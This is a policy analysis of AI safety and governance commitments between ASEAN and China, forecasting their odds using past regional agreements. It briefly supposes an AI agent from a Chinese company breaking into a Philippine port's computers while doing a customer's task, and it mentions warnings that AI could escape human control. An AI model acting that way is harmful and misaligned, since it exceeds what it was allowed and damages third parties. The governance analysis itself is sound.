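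"AI security" is ambiguous here because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The promise might refer to preventing accidents, keeping hackers out of AI systems, or controlling what a chatbot says about politics. China's domestic rules cover all three. Since 2023, companies have had to assess many generative AI services and register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering them to the public. Much of that assessment concerns political content, but the system also gives Chinese officials test information about models that Southeast Asians may use. None of the published promises entitles neighbouring countries to see that information.

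The newest joint body focuses mainly on industry. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened the China-ASEAN Artificial Intelligence Industry Innovation Center in Beijing on 24 May 2026, according to SESEC's *New China-ASEAN AI Cooperation Mechanism Launched in Beijing*. Three of its four priorities are using large language models in factories, encouraging trade and investment, and building infrastructure and skills. The fourth is governance, meaning coordinated technical standards and tools for putting rules into practice. At the opening, Kao called for moving beyond governance principles towards wider deployment.

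China has set up other projects around the centre. A separate AI application centre in Nanning, near the Vietnamese border, shows Chinese products to visiting officials, and a new financing alliance is meant to bring Chinese AI projects to the Southeast Asian market, according to *How China and ASEAN plan to finance joint projects* (Table.Media, 2026). *Sino-ASEAN ties seen as key to forging inclusive AI* (Cheng, China Daily, 2026) reports that more than 100 officials and academics attended a training programme and a seminar on AI governance in Kuala Lumpur in January. In July, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years.

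ASEAN and China have made 2027 their Year of AI cooperation. At the Manila summit on 16 November, Premier Li Qiang offered cooperation on "AI plus", China's term for applying AI across the economy, and spoke of driving regional growth, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier pledges stronger AI cooperation with ASEAN* (2026).

| Text or body | Safety content | Industrial content |
|---|---|---|
| Plan of action, 2026–2030 | Dialogue on AI governance; research and training that include security | Research and training to spread the use of AI |
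| Digital governance initiative, December 2025 | Coordination on "AI security"; sharing of cyber threats | Compatible data contracts; aligned industry standards |
| Industry centre, May 2026 | Technical standards and governance tools | AI in factories, trade, investment and infrastructure |
| Year of AI cooperation, 2027 | None in Li's announcement | "AI plus" projects for growth |

The entries in the safety column would help little in an actual case. Suppose a gang in a Cambodian scam compound downloads a Chinese model and uses it to imitate the voices of Malaysians' relatives. Malaysia could raise the matter in a policy dialogue or propose a technical standard through the Beijing centre, but could not require the developer to explain how it had tested the model for such misuse. If Chinese regulators had noticed the problem first, they would not have had to warn Malaysia.

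Industrial cooperation is more likely than safety cooperation to produce results. China's companies want customers, Southeast Asian governments want cheap AI for hospitals and farms, and an industry ministry can organize trade fairs and factory projects. It has less authority over safety information, which other agencies and the companies hold. A joint testing scheme would probably need the participation of China's Cyberspace Administration, or of a laboratory with official permission to share results.

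### The organisation in Shanghai

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the most formal of the new bodies and the fastest to form. Li Qiang proposed it on 26 July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing it on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. It is outside the United Nations system, although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing ceremony.

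*Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) reports that Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar signed that day. Brunei and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to seven of ASEAN's eleven members. Brunei sent a minister, while Vietnam sent the diplomat temporarily in charge of its Beijing embassy. Neither report lists the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand or Timor-Leste as signatories.

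Membership does not match the disputes in the South China Sea. Three of ASEAN's four claimants there have joined, all but the Philippines, while Singapore and Thailand, which have no claim, have stayed out. Vietnam signed even though it has spent five years building up its reefs against China. Governments evidently expect AI cooperation to continue whatever happens at sea, as trade mostly has.

The agreement's published aims are broad. Members will promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, an intergovernmental communications body, also lists wider access to AI technologies and services. Neither summary mentions tests, incident reports, inspections or limits on developers. A treaty that founds an organisation usually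 commits members to attend and contribute, and leaves the substance to later decisions, so the agreement's legal force is little evidence of how much it requires of them.

China has ratified the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 38 founding members, according to a blog post that relays a foreign ministry briefing from November (Mchunu, 2026). The ministry said China would now work to get the organisation running, focusing on practical cooperation and training for poorer countries. The organisation has not begun to operate, so nobody can yet judge whether members keep its rules.

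WAICO could still matter for safety if its members adopted common standards for testing models. Chinese developers, who supply many of the freely downloadable models that Southeast Asian companies use, would have a reason to follow them. An organisation based in Shanghai would also have easier access to Chinese regulators than an ASEAN office in Kuala Lumpur. But the United States has not joined, so WAICO's standards would not reach American developers. And if seven ASEAN members adopted WAICO's standards while the rest did not, ASEAN would find it harder to agree on standards of its own. WAICO is another institution of the kind Alden describes, in which China helps to choose the rules.

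### Japan, the United States and other partners

ASEAN's AI texts with other partners are not noticeably stricter than those with China. The statement on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI that its leaders adopted with the United States in Vientiane in October 2024 was also non-binding. Safety then became less prominent in American policy under President Trump. The main American offer to the region is now Pax Silica, a group formed in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for chips and AI. The group, which includes the Philippines and Singapore, does not test models either.

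In January 2026, Kao proposed that ASEAN and Japan collaborate on safe and reliable AI through ASEAN's working group and the planned safety network, whereas his remarks in Beijing stressed deployment. The difference is one of emphasis, since ASEAN did not propose reporting or inspection to Japan.

Australia may offer more. On 16 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a digital package with ASEAN that includes developing AI safety standards, but he gave few details about funding or how it would work, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026). His government also plans to introduce a law in early 2027 that would make companies allow independent evaluations of their models. If the law passes and the results are public, Southeast Asian regulators could read them without negotiating for access. The day after Albanese's announcement,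 India and ASEAN promised to use AI responsibly and ethically in managing disasters, including for early warnings, according to IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026).

ASEAN's promises to friendlier partners, and its members' promises to one another, are no stronger than its promises to China. This weakens the case that distrust over the South China Sea is the main reason the texts with China are thin. The members have little experience of regulating AI, worry about missing its economic benefits, and make few of the most capable models, so they can promise little about how others develop them. Distrust may matter more once somebody proposes a text that requires governments to share secrets.

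Singapore has gone further with some other partners, running joint tests of AI models with Britain, Japan and other members of an international network of government AI institutes set up in November 2024. China is not a member, and no comparable testing between China and an ASEAN state is public.

### What ASEAN's members want from China

Several ASEAN members mainly want access to AI technology. At the Shanghai conference in July, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, called for developing countries to get advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global. Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, said that WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica, and another Indonesian official praised WAICO for sharing technology fairly. Kazakhstan already belongs to both groups, which supports Airlangga's view.

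Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, wanted AI to help catch online scammers and welcomed China's participation in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence on them. Scams are a likelier subject for early cooperation than the risks of advanced AI, because Chinese citizens lose money to the same gangs. But the Regional Forum's slow argument over how to define a scam is a reason to be cautious about expecting quick agreement even on this subject.

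Vietnam has put more weight on trust. In September its deputy science minister, Hoang Minh, told a meeting that safe AI depends on each country's capacity to govern it and on trust among partners, according to Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam proposes three areas of AI cooperation between ASEAN and China* (2026). The emphasis on national capacity also suits a government that would not welcome foreign inspectors.

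Malaysia has made the most direct request. On 16 November, the day Li Qiang offered "AI plus" cooperation, it called for ASEAN and China to work together on governance frameworks and regulatory safeguards against emerging risks, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). Malaysia is well placed to pursue this because it is ASEAN's coordinator for China, a founding member of WAICO and the future host of the safety network. It has not publicly proposed a text, so it is unclear whether it wants testing and warnings or another set of principles.

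As the next Chair, Singapore will lead ASEAN through the Year of AI cooperation. In June, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, set out plans to help small firms use AI, invest in shared language models and governance toolkits, make it easier to move data across borders, and align members' approaches to AI governance (Baharudin, 2026). Teo also argued that most countries cannot realistically own every part of their AI systems and should concentrate on governing them well and choosing their own partners. Singapore's plans are mostly economic, but an agreed approach to governance among ASEAN's eleven members would make it easier to negotiate safeguards with China later.

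Singapore has taken its more ambitious ideas to the United Nations. In September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that countries need common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution to manage AI's risks, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). The UN makes sense as a venue for a small state that uses both American and Chinese technology. An agreement between ASEAN and China would cover only one of the two countries that build the most capable models, while at the UN Singapore could ask both to accept the same rules.

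## What the cases have in common and what they imply for each kind of AI commitment

The AI texts that ASEAN and China have adopted are less than three years old, too recent to show whether anyone will keep them, so the evidence has to come from older agreements. That record consists of thirteen cases, two of which take two rows each because they contain promises with very different histories. The cost to China is a judgement about how much it would have to give up by complying.

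| Case | Time to agreement | Legal form | Who can see a breach | Cost to China of complying | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional Forum, preventive diplomacy | 7 years | Non-binding | Nobody has the task | Very low | Hardly used |
| Declaration, uninhabited features | 10 years | Non-binding | Anyone with satellite images | Low | Yes, with one disputed allegation |
| Declaration, self-restraint | 10 years | Non-binding | Anyone, but nobody can rule on it | High | No |
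| Code of Conduct | 13 years so far | Undecided | Undecided | High | No text |
| Naval encounter code | 14 years | Non-binding | The crews | Low | Mostly |
| China–Philippines hotline | Not public | Non-binding | The caller | High during a clash | No |
| Second Thomas Shoal | 5 weeks | Non-binding, unpublished | Both coast guards | Low | Mostly |
| Nuclear-zone protocol | 31 years so far | Binding once ratified | Nobody before a war | Low | Unsigned |
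| Free trade area | 4 years | Binding, with arbitration | Importers | Moderate, repaid in exports | Yes |
| Currency swaps | 10 years | Binding | Central banks | High in a crisis | Never used |
| Haze treaty | 5 years | Binding, no penalties | Anyone, by satellite | None; China is not a party | Not by Indonesia |
| SARS statement | 2 months | Non-binding | Often nobody until people fall ill abroad | High for local officials | Partly |
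| Mekong river levels | 4 months | Promise, now a memorandum | Staff at Thai river gauges | Low | Yes |
| Mekong dam operations | Not public | Promise | The Mekong River Commission | High | Not by October 2024 |
| Cyber norms | 5 months | Non-binding | Rarely anyone | Low, since spying is allowed | Unclear |

China took only four months to extend its river data to the whole year after a satellite study exposed the gap in 2020. ASEAN's ministers took only five months to subscribe to cyber norms, which China had already accepted at the United Nations.

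### What goes with agreement and what goes with compliance

The quickest agreements followed a shock or used an existing text. The June 2024 clash at Second Thomas Shoal, the SARS epidemic and the Mekong study each gave China a reason to settle within months. ASEAN's ministers adopted existing cyber norms, and the leaders adopted a naval code that most of the navies were already using. The leaders applied that code to the South China Sea 14 months after China proposed interim measures to manage risks there. When the parties had to define a disputed area or restrict their own ships, they usually needed a decade or more.

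The nuclear-zone protocol does not fit this pattern. China would give up little by signing and has offered to do so, but the reservations of other nuclear powers and hesitation inside ASEAN have delayed the signing. The naval encounter code also required little of anyone and still took 14 years, partly because China disliked the word "code".

China has accepted twelve of the promises in the table. It has kept five of them fully or mostly: the clause on uninhabited features, the naval code, the shoal understanding, the tariff cuts and the river data. It has failed on self-restraint, the hotline and the dam data. Its record on disease warnings is mixed, and the other three promises have had no clear test.

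For each of the five commitments that China kept, somebody with a reason to complain could detect a breach within days, and China gave up little by complying or got something in return. Outsiders saw the three failures too, so visibility alone does not ensure compliance. The failures differ mainly in that compliance would have taken something valuable from a Chinese agency or company, which would have had to leave reefs undredged, answer the telephone during a clash or publish plans for water releases.

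Whether a promise is legally binding is a much weaker predictor of whether it is kept. Four of the five promises that China kept are non-binding. The haze treaty is binding, and Indonesia has not kept it.

These conclusions rest on only thirteen cases. *China, ASEAN join forces to build stronger community with shared future* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) cites China's mission to ASEAN as saying that the two sides have 66 cooperation mechanisms, more than ASEAN has with any other partner. The thirteen cases are the best documented and the most similar to some AI commitment. This selection favours talks that produced a text, because proposals dropped at the first meeting seldom leave a record. The same governments also appear in most of the cases, so the cases are not independent.

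The cost column could also be biased by hindsight, because a promise looks easy to keep once a government has kept it. If China had built a base on Scarborough Shoal, the clause on uninhabited features would now look hard to keep.

### Forecasts for each kind of commitment

The figures below are judgements, and another careful reader of the same record could differ by 15 or 20 points on the mid-range ones. A text counts as adopted if China and at least six ASEAN members adopt it, in any legal form, by the end of 2030. Contact points have two rows, one without a duty to warn and one with it. The last column assumes the parties adopt the text. They keep a text if they act differently because of it in its first two years.

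| Kind of commitment | Closest case | Chance of a text by 2030 | Chance of its being kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Cyber norms | 90% | 10% |
| Contact points | Regional Forum's cyber directory | 55% | 50% |
| Contact points with a duty to warn | SARS statement | 15% | 20% |
| Joint testing and standards | Free trade area | 40% | 40% |
| Encounter rules for uncrewed craft | Naval encounter code | 20% | 50% |
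| Limits on military AI | Nuclear-zone protocol | 10% | 10% |
| Limits on the most capable models | None close | 2% | 40% |

A statement of shared principles is close to certain. Global Times' *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026) reports that the November 2026 summit released documents on energy and even forestry, so a whole year of AI cooperation should produce one on AI. Like the cyber norms, it would probably cover only what the parties already do, and its main benefit would be to give officials in poorer countries a list of tasks. The main doubt is whether it would include anything specific on safety, since China's offers have concentrated on industry.

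Contact points are the least demanding arrangement that involves any action. Governments have agreed to name them for disease, maritime emergencies and cyber incidents. A duty to warn is much harder to obtain because it applies when a government would rather say nothing. The worked example below includes both.

Joint testing resembles trade more than security. Li (2026), in *Remarks by Chinese Premier Li Qiang at the 29th China-ASEAN Summit*, called for stronger connections in "mechanisms, standards and rules" and offered to explore aligning China's plans with ASEAN's new digital economy agreement. Chinese companies want customers in the region, and a common test would save them from repeating the same proof in each of ASEAN's eleven member states. If a regulator ignored the agreed method and rejected a company's product, the company would complain, much as an importer does about a wrong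 tariff.

The main doubt about testing is what the tests would cover. Governments could agree on how to check a medical chatbot's accuracy in Thai without ever addressing whether a model helps an amateur attack a power grid. They may also want to keep the results of tests for dangerous abilities secret. The 40 percent estimate therefore covers any common test method, and the chance of one that includes dangerous abilities is perhaps 10 percent.

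The naval code is a good model for encounter rules for uncrewed craft, but it took 14 years, which is a bad sign. Navies could move faster by adding a few paragraphs to the existing code, for example on how a drone boat with nobody aboard identifies itself by radio. They would probably follow such rules about as well as they follow the present ones. But the rules would not cover a coast guard that used drones to harass supply boats, just as the code does not cover its crewed ships now. Losing a drone also kills nobody, so captains would have one less reason to be careful.

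China would most likely agree to limits on military AI that don't constrain it. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China could repeat this commitment to ASEAN without changing any plan, just as it could sign the nuclear-zone protocol, so such a text has little chance of changing its conduct. The main uncertainty is whether the global rules being drafted in Geneva will give ASEAN a text to borrow.

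Limits on the most capable models have no close precedent in the region. China would not accept limits on its leading companies in an agreement that did not also limit American ones. An agreement between China and ASEAN would therefore have to follow a deal between Washington and Beijing, and would mostly set the rules for inspectors' access to data centres in places such as Malaysia. It would be more likely to be kept than an agreement on military AI, but only because the US-China deal would bring its own inspections. The main uncertainty is whether there will be a large AI accident, which could change what Washington and Beijing want within weeks.

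### An incident-notification arrangement under Singapore

Suppose that early in 2027 Singapore proposes a non-binding agreement to China. Each of the twelve governments would name an office that answers at any hour. When a government learns that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm across a border, its office would warn the others within 72 hours. The offices would hold a drill every year.

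Singapore has announced nothing of the kind. Its theme for 2027 is "Deeper Integration, Wider Partnerships", and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's priorities are closer links in finance, digital technology and energy (Tham, 2026, *Singapore to prioritise deeper integration and wider partnerships as ASEAN chair*). But in October its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, warned about increasingly autonomous AI agents (CNA, 2026, *Singapore to push for deeper ASEAN integration, wider partnerships as bloc chair*), and at the same event he called international agreements the "good brakes" that let countries move fast in AI and synthetic biology (Devaraj, 2026, *S’pore to deepen integration, widen external ties as ASEAN chair in 2027*).

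The proposal would have about four years to succeed, from early 2027 to the end of 2030. The chance of a text can be estimated in steps.

1. **Start from the record.** Ten of the cases needed China's consent and have a known starting date. In four of them (trade, SARS, the shoal and the river data) the parties finished within four years. That gives 40 percent.
2. **Allow for forgotten failures.** The record favours talks that produced something. Lower the figure to 30 percent.
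3. **Consider the subject.** Naming an office costs little, and these governments have done it several times. Raise it to 55 percent.
4. **Consider the calendar.** ASEAN and China have made 2027 their Year of AI Cooperation, Malaysia coordinates ASEAN's relations with China until July and has asked for joint safeguards, and China will want results to announce. Raise it to 70 percent.
5. **Consider the obstacles.** Twelve governments have to agree on what an "incident" is, a word that has already held up the Code of Conduct. Singapore's own AI agenda puts adoption by small firms first, as Baharudin reported, and the leaders' May 2026 declaration on AI also concerned small businesses, according to The Nation. ASEAN's safety network, the natural host, has not opened. Lower the figure to 55 percent.

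The result covers any text that names contact points, but most versions would probably omit the 72-hour duty. The current ASEAN-China plan contains no such duty, and ASEAN has gone no further with friendlier partners. If one in four texts that name contact points kept the duty, the chance of a text with it would be about 14 percent.

China's record gives a rough idea of whether it would send a warning. In five episodes its officials had news or received a call that was urgent for a neighbour: SARS in 2002, H7N9 bird flu in 2013, COVID-19 in 2019, the cut in the Mekong's flow in late 2020, and the hotline call of August 2023. They responded promptly in only one of the five, the bird flu outbreak. Typhoon Yagi in 2024 could count as another success, but officials do not risk being blamed for a typhoon.

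The chance that the parties adopt a duty to warn by 2030, and that China then honours it when the news is bad, is therefore about 3 percent (14 percent times 20 percent). The other governments might do no better. No ASEAN member has a long record of voluntarily reporting its own failures, and Laos began building a dam without giving the notice that a binding treaty required.

The figure covers very different kinds of incident. According to Global Times, the disease control centre in Chongzuo, a Chinese city on the Vietnamese border, runs a bilingual AI platform for early disease detection with neighbouring Vietnamese provinces. Suppose a software update makes the platform miss dengue cases for two weeks. China would probably tell Vietnam, because both sides depend on the system, Vietnamese doctors would soon notice the missing cases, and an early warning would let them check their records.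 Now suppose an AI agent built by a Chinese company breaks into a Philippine port's computers while carrying out a customer's task. China would probably stay silent, because by warning the Philippines it would admit fault, anger a powerful firm and give Manila grounds for complaint, and investigators might never trace the intrusion.

Singapore could improve these odds through the agreement's design. A monthly report, sent even when nothing has happened, like readings from a river gauge, would spare officials from deciding each time whether to speak. A clause stating that a warning admits no liability would protect the sender, much as a "without prejudice" clause protects territorial claims. The Chinese office would need to be in or near the Cyberspace Administration, which already collects test results from companies, because the foreign ministry could only pass on questions. With all of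 this, one warning in three might be a fair estimate. But each added feature would make the text harder to agree on, so the overall chance might not rise.

### Where the analogy could mislead

Many of the cases concern reefs and ships, and AI involves no territory, so the record may understate the chances of agreement on AI. Among the cases that needed China's consent and have a known starting date, three of the six outside the South China Sea took four years or less, compared with one of the four inside it. Vietnam's decision to join China's AI organisation while building up its reefs also suggests that governments keep AI separate from territorial disputes.

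The same split between maritime and other promises does not help explain compliance. China has kept three of its five promises about the sea and only two of its seven on other subjects, though three of those seven have not been properly tested. These numbers are tiny, but they give no reason to think that a promise is easier to keep when it does not involve territory. Officials in Wuhan, for example, hid an epidemic that had nothing to do with maritime claims.

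Few of the companies that build the leading AI models are in Southeast Asia. The region's own models are more modest. Baharudin describes SEA-LION, an open model that Singapore developed for Southeast Asian languages, with more than 200,000 downloads. A promise by Cambodia or Brunei to limit frontier training would therefore change nothing, and most of the obligations would fall on China. ASEAN would have to offer China something in return, such as access to its markets, which suggests using the digital economy talks under the trade agreement.

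China's government has more power over its AI companies than Indonesia's has over the plantations that burn land, and it already makes many of those companies register their services before release. So the haze treaty, in which a government promised more than it could deliver, is a better warning about Southeast Asian regulators than about Chinese ones. China's government is more likely to choose not to keep a commitment than to be unable to keep it.

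Breaches of an AI promise are harder to see than a new runway. This is the most serious difference from the earlier cases, because China has kept only promises whose breach would quickly show. But once a Chinese company publishes a model for anyone to download, a laboratory in Singapore can test it without asking permission, much as the Mekong Dam Monitor tracks reservoirs by satellite. An agreement on testing released models could therefore have independent checks from its first day. A limit on training or on secret military software could not, because outsiders cannot test a model that a company or an army keeps to itself.

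American companies supply much of the AI that Southeast Asians use, but the United States would not be a party to any ASEAN–China text. A warning system that covered only Chinese accidents would look like an accusation to Beijing and leave ASEAN members without news of failures in American products. Singapore could offer Washington the same text in parallel. ASEAN and the United States mark fifty years of relations in 2027, as Tham notes, which gives the Chair an occasion to make the offer. An ordinary contact list would be a small commitment for Washington, but a duty to warn would put it in the same position as China.

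ASEAN's members also differ in their alignment. Seven have joined China's AI organisation, while the Philippines and Singapore belong to the American-led chip group Pax Silica. Because ASEAN decides by consensus, this could block a common text, which is one reason the figures above are low. A smaller group could go first, because no rule stops individual governments from signing a political text with China. The shoal understanding has two parties, and the newest Mekong memorandum has six. The drawback is that the region would have a patchwork of agreements, and China would negotiate with each group on its own terms.

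Because AI agreements don't involve territory, a text is somewhat more likely than the sea cases imply. But because breaches can be hidden, it is less likely that anyone will keep to it. The region is therefore likely to produce many AI documents and few changes in conduct, roughly as it has on cyber issues.

### Three years is a long time in AI

The speed of the technology is a separate objection, since AI is changing faster than any of the reefs or rivers in these cases did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the price would fall roughly 2,200-fold over a three-year negotiation, so a task that costs 10,000 dollars of AI use when the talks open would cost less than five dollars when they close. The Code of Conduct talks have lasted thirteen years,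 which is too long for the same calculation to give a meaningful figure.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year, which is still 125- to 1,000-fold over three years. The rate varies by type of task and may slow, but a treaty draft would go out of date under any of these estimates.

As AI capabilities get cheaper, more people can use them to cause harm. Negotiators might write duties for the few rich laboratories able to create a danger, but by the time the agreement is signed, a criminal gang could afford the same capability. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer's own graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. In cyber skills, the gap between the best open model and the best closed ones was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data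 Insights*, and the leading open model, GLM-5.3, comes from a Chinese company, Z.ai. Once thousands of people have copies of an open model, its developer cannot withdraw it.

Balakrishnan's own example of successful rule-making shows how slow the process can be. He cited the United Nations High Seas Treaty, which members adopted by consensus in 2023 and which came into force more than two years later, in January 2026.

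A ceiling on computing power or a list of forbidden abilities goes out of date quickly as AI advances. A hotline lasts longer, as does a promise to meet every six months and test whatever models are then in use. The parties to the tariff agreement fixed the dates first and filled in the details later. Governments could do the same for AI by agreeing on a schedule of tests and leaving the contents to technicians, who would update them without a new summit. Those that distrust each other may find this hard to accept, because they would be signing before knowing what they had promised.

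Faster AI progress could also help the region reach an agreement, because it makes a cross-border AI accident more likely before 2030. Such an accident would be the kind of shock that produced the SARS statement in two months. The resulting text would probably be short, sincere and focused on that accident.

### What analysts say about military AI in the region

Southeast Asia's defence institutes want more than their ministers have promised. In August 2025, six months after the ministers' statement on military AI, researchers and officers from nine ASEAN countries met unofficially in Pattaya, Thailand. NADI's *Chairman’s Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025) lists their proposals.

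The Bruneian speaker saw gaps in the ministers' statement and warned that they raised the risk of misperception and miscalculation. She proposed a code of practice with common standards for managing incidents. An Indonesian admiral proposed a binding code of conduct with operational limits and a centre for sharing intelligence about AI threats. Malaysia's defence institute also favoured binding rules, but only in the long term. An academic from Malaysia's defence university warned that AI could one day escape human control, and suggested handling the risks through the existing ASEAN Cyber Defence Network instead of a new body.

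The milder joint recommendations call for a "Code of Responsible Military AI" without making it binding, and say that ministers "could look into" the intelligence centre. A Myanmar officer at the meeting explained that non-interference and consensus preserve unity but can slow the adoption of strong policies. ASEAN's draft code for the South China Sea lost its legal force in much the same way in 1999, before China had objected to anything.

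The joint recommendations also lack a rule for what a drone should do when it meets a foreign ship, which Horowitz and Scharre had suggested to governments four years earlier. The participants were more interested in using AI for disaster relief, training and watching the sea. The Philippine government shares this interest. President Marcos promised to promote responsible AI for early warning and maritime awareness, according to The Star's *Philippines’ 2026 chairmanship of Asean to test Marcos’ balancing act* (2025). Better surveillance could make breaches of maritime promises easier to see, even if it doesn't limit weapons.

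Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman, a researcher at RSIS in Singapore, made the most practical suggestions. He wanted defence officials to talk to the civilian working group that writes ASEAN's AI guides, because the two sit in separate parts of ASEAN. He also proposed testing AI on non-combat tasks in joint exercises and using the lessons to design confidence-building measures. China takes part in some of those exercises through the ADMM-Plus, so this would be a way to involve it without negotiating a text first.

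In *On ASEAN cooperation in the field of Artificial Intelligence in defence sector*, an article in a Vietnamese defence journal, Nguyen Khanh and Huy San (2025) argue that AI could prevent miscalculation by giving commanders earlier warning. They also worry that governments will turn to force more readily if few of their own soldiers would die, a concern that applies directly to uncrewed boats around disputed reefs. They call the ministers' statement an "important legal framework", but it creates no legal duties.

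Chinese specialists on Southeast Asia tend to treat AI cooperation with ASEAN as a civilian subject. Xu Liping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that AI governance could be an area for breakthroughs and that ASEAN countries can join the international mechanisms China is promoting. He suggested starting with training and exchanges, and did not mention armed forces.

China's official position on autonomous weapons is narrower than its language suggests. Its 2018 paper for the United Nations talks defined the weapons of concern as those that act without any human control, kill regardless of circumstances and cannot be stopped once launched. Armies have little use for such weapons. Like the nuclear-zone protocol, a ban with this definition would require China to give up almost nothing, and it would not restrict China's drones.

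On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft them. The governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. Russia has resisted binding rules, and the United States wanted a slower route to a non-binding text.

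A global text from the Geneva talks would give ASEAN something to borrow, and ASEAN has moved fastest when others had done the drafting. It would also include the United States, which a regional agreement with China cannot do. Until the text exists, any government that dislikes a regional proposal can say that Geneva should finish first. ASEAN subscribed to the UN's cyber norms three years after experts had agreed on them. If a text were agreed in late 2028, the same delay would mean ASEAN subscribed in 2031. The Geneva talks therefore make a regional commitment on autonomous weapons more likely in the 2030s but do little to improve its chances before then.
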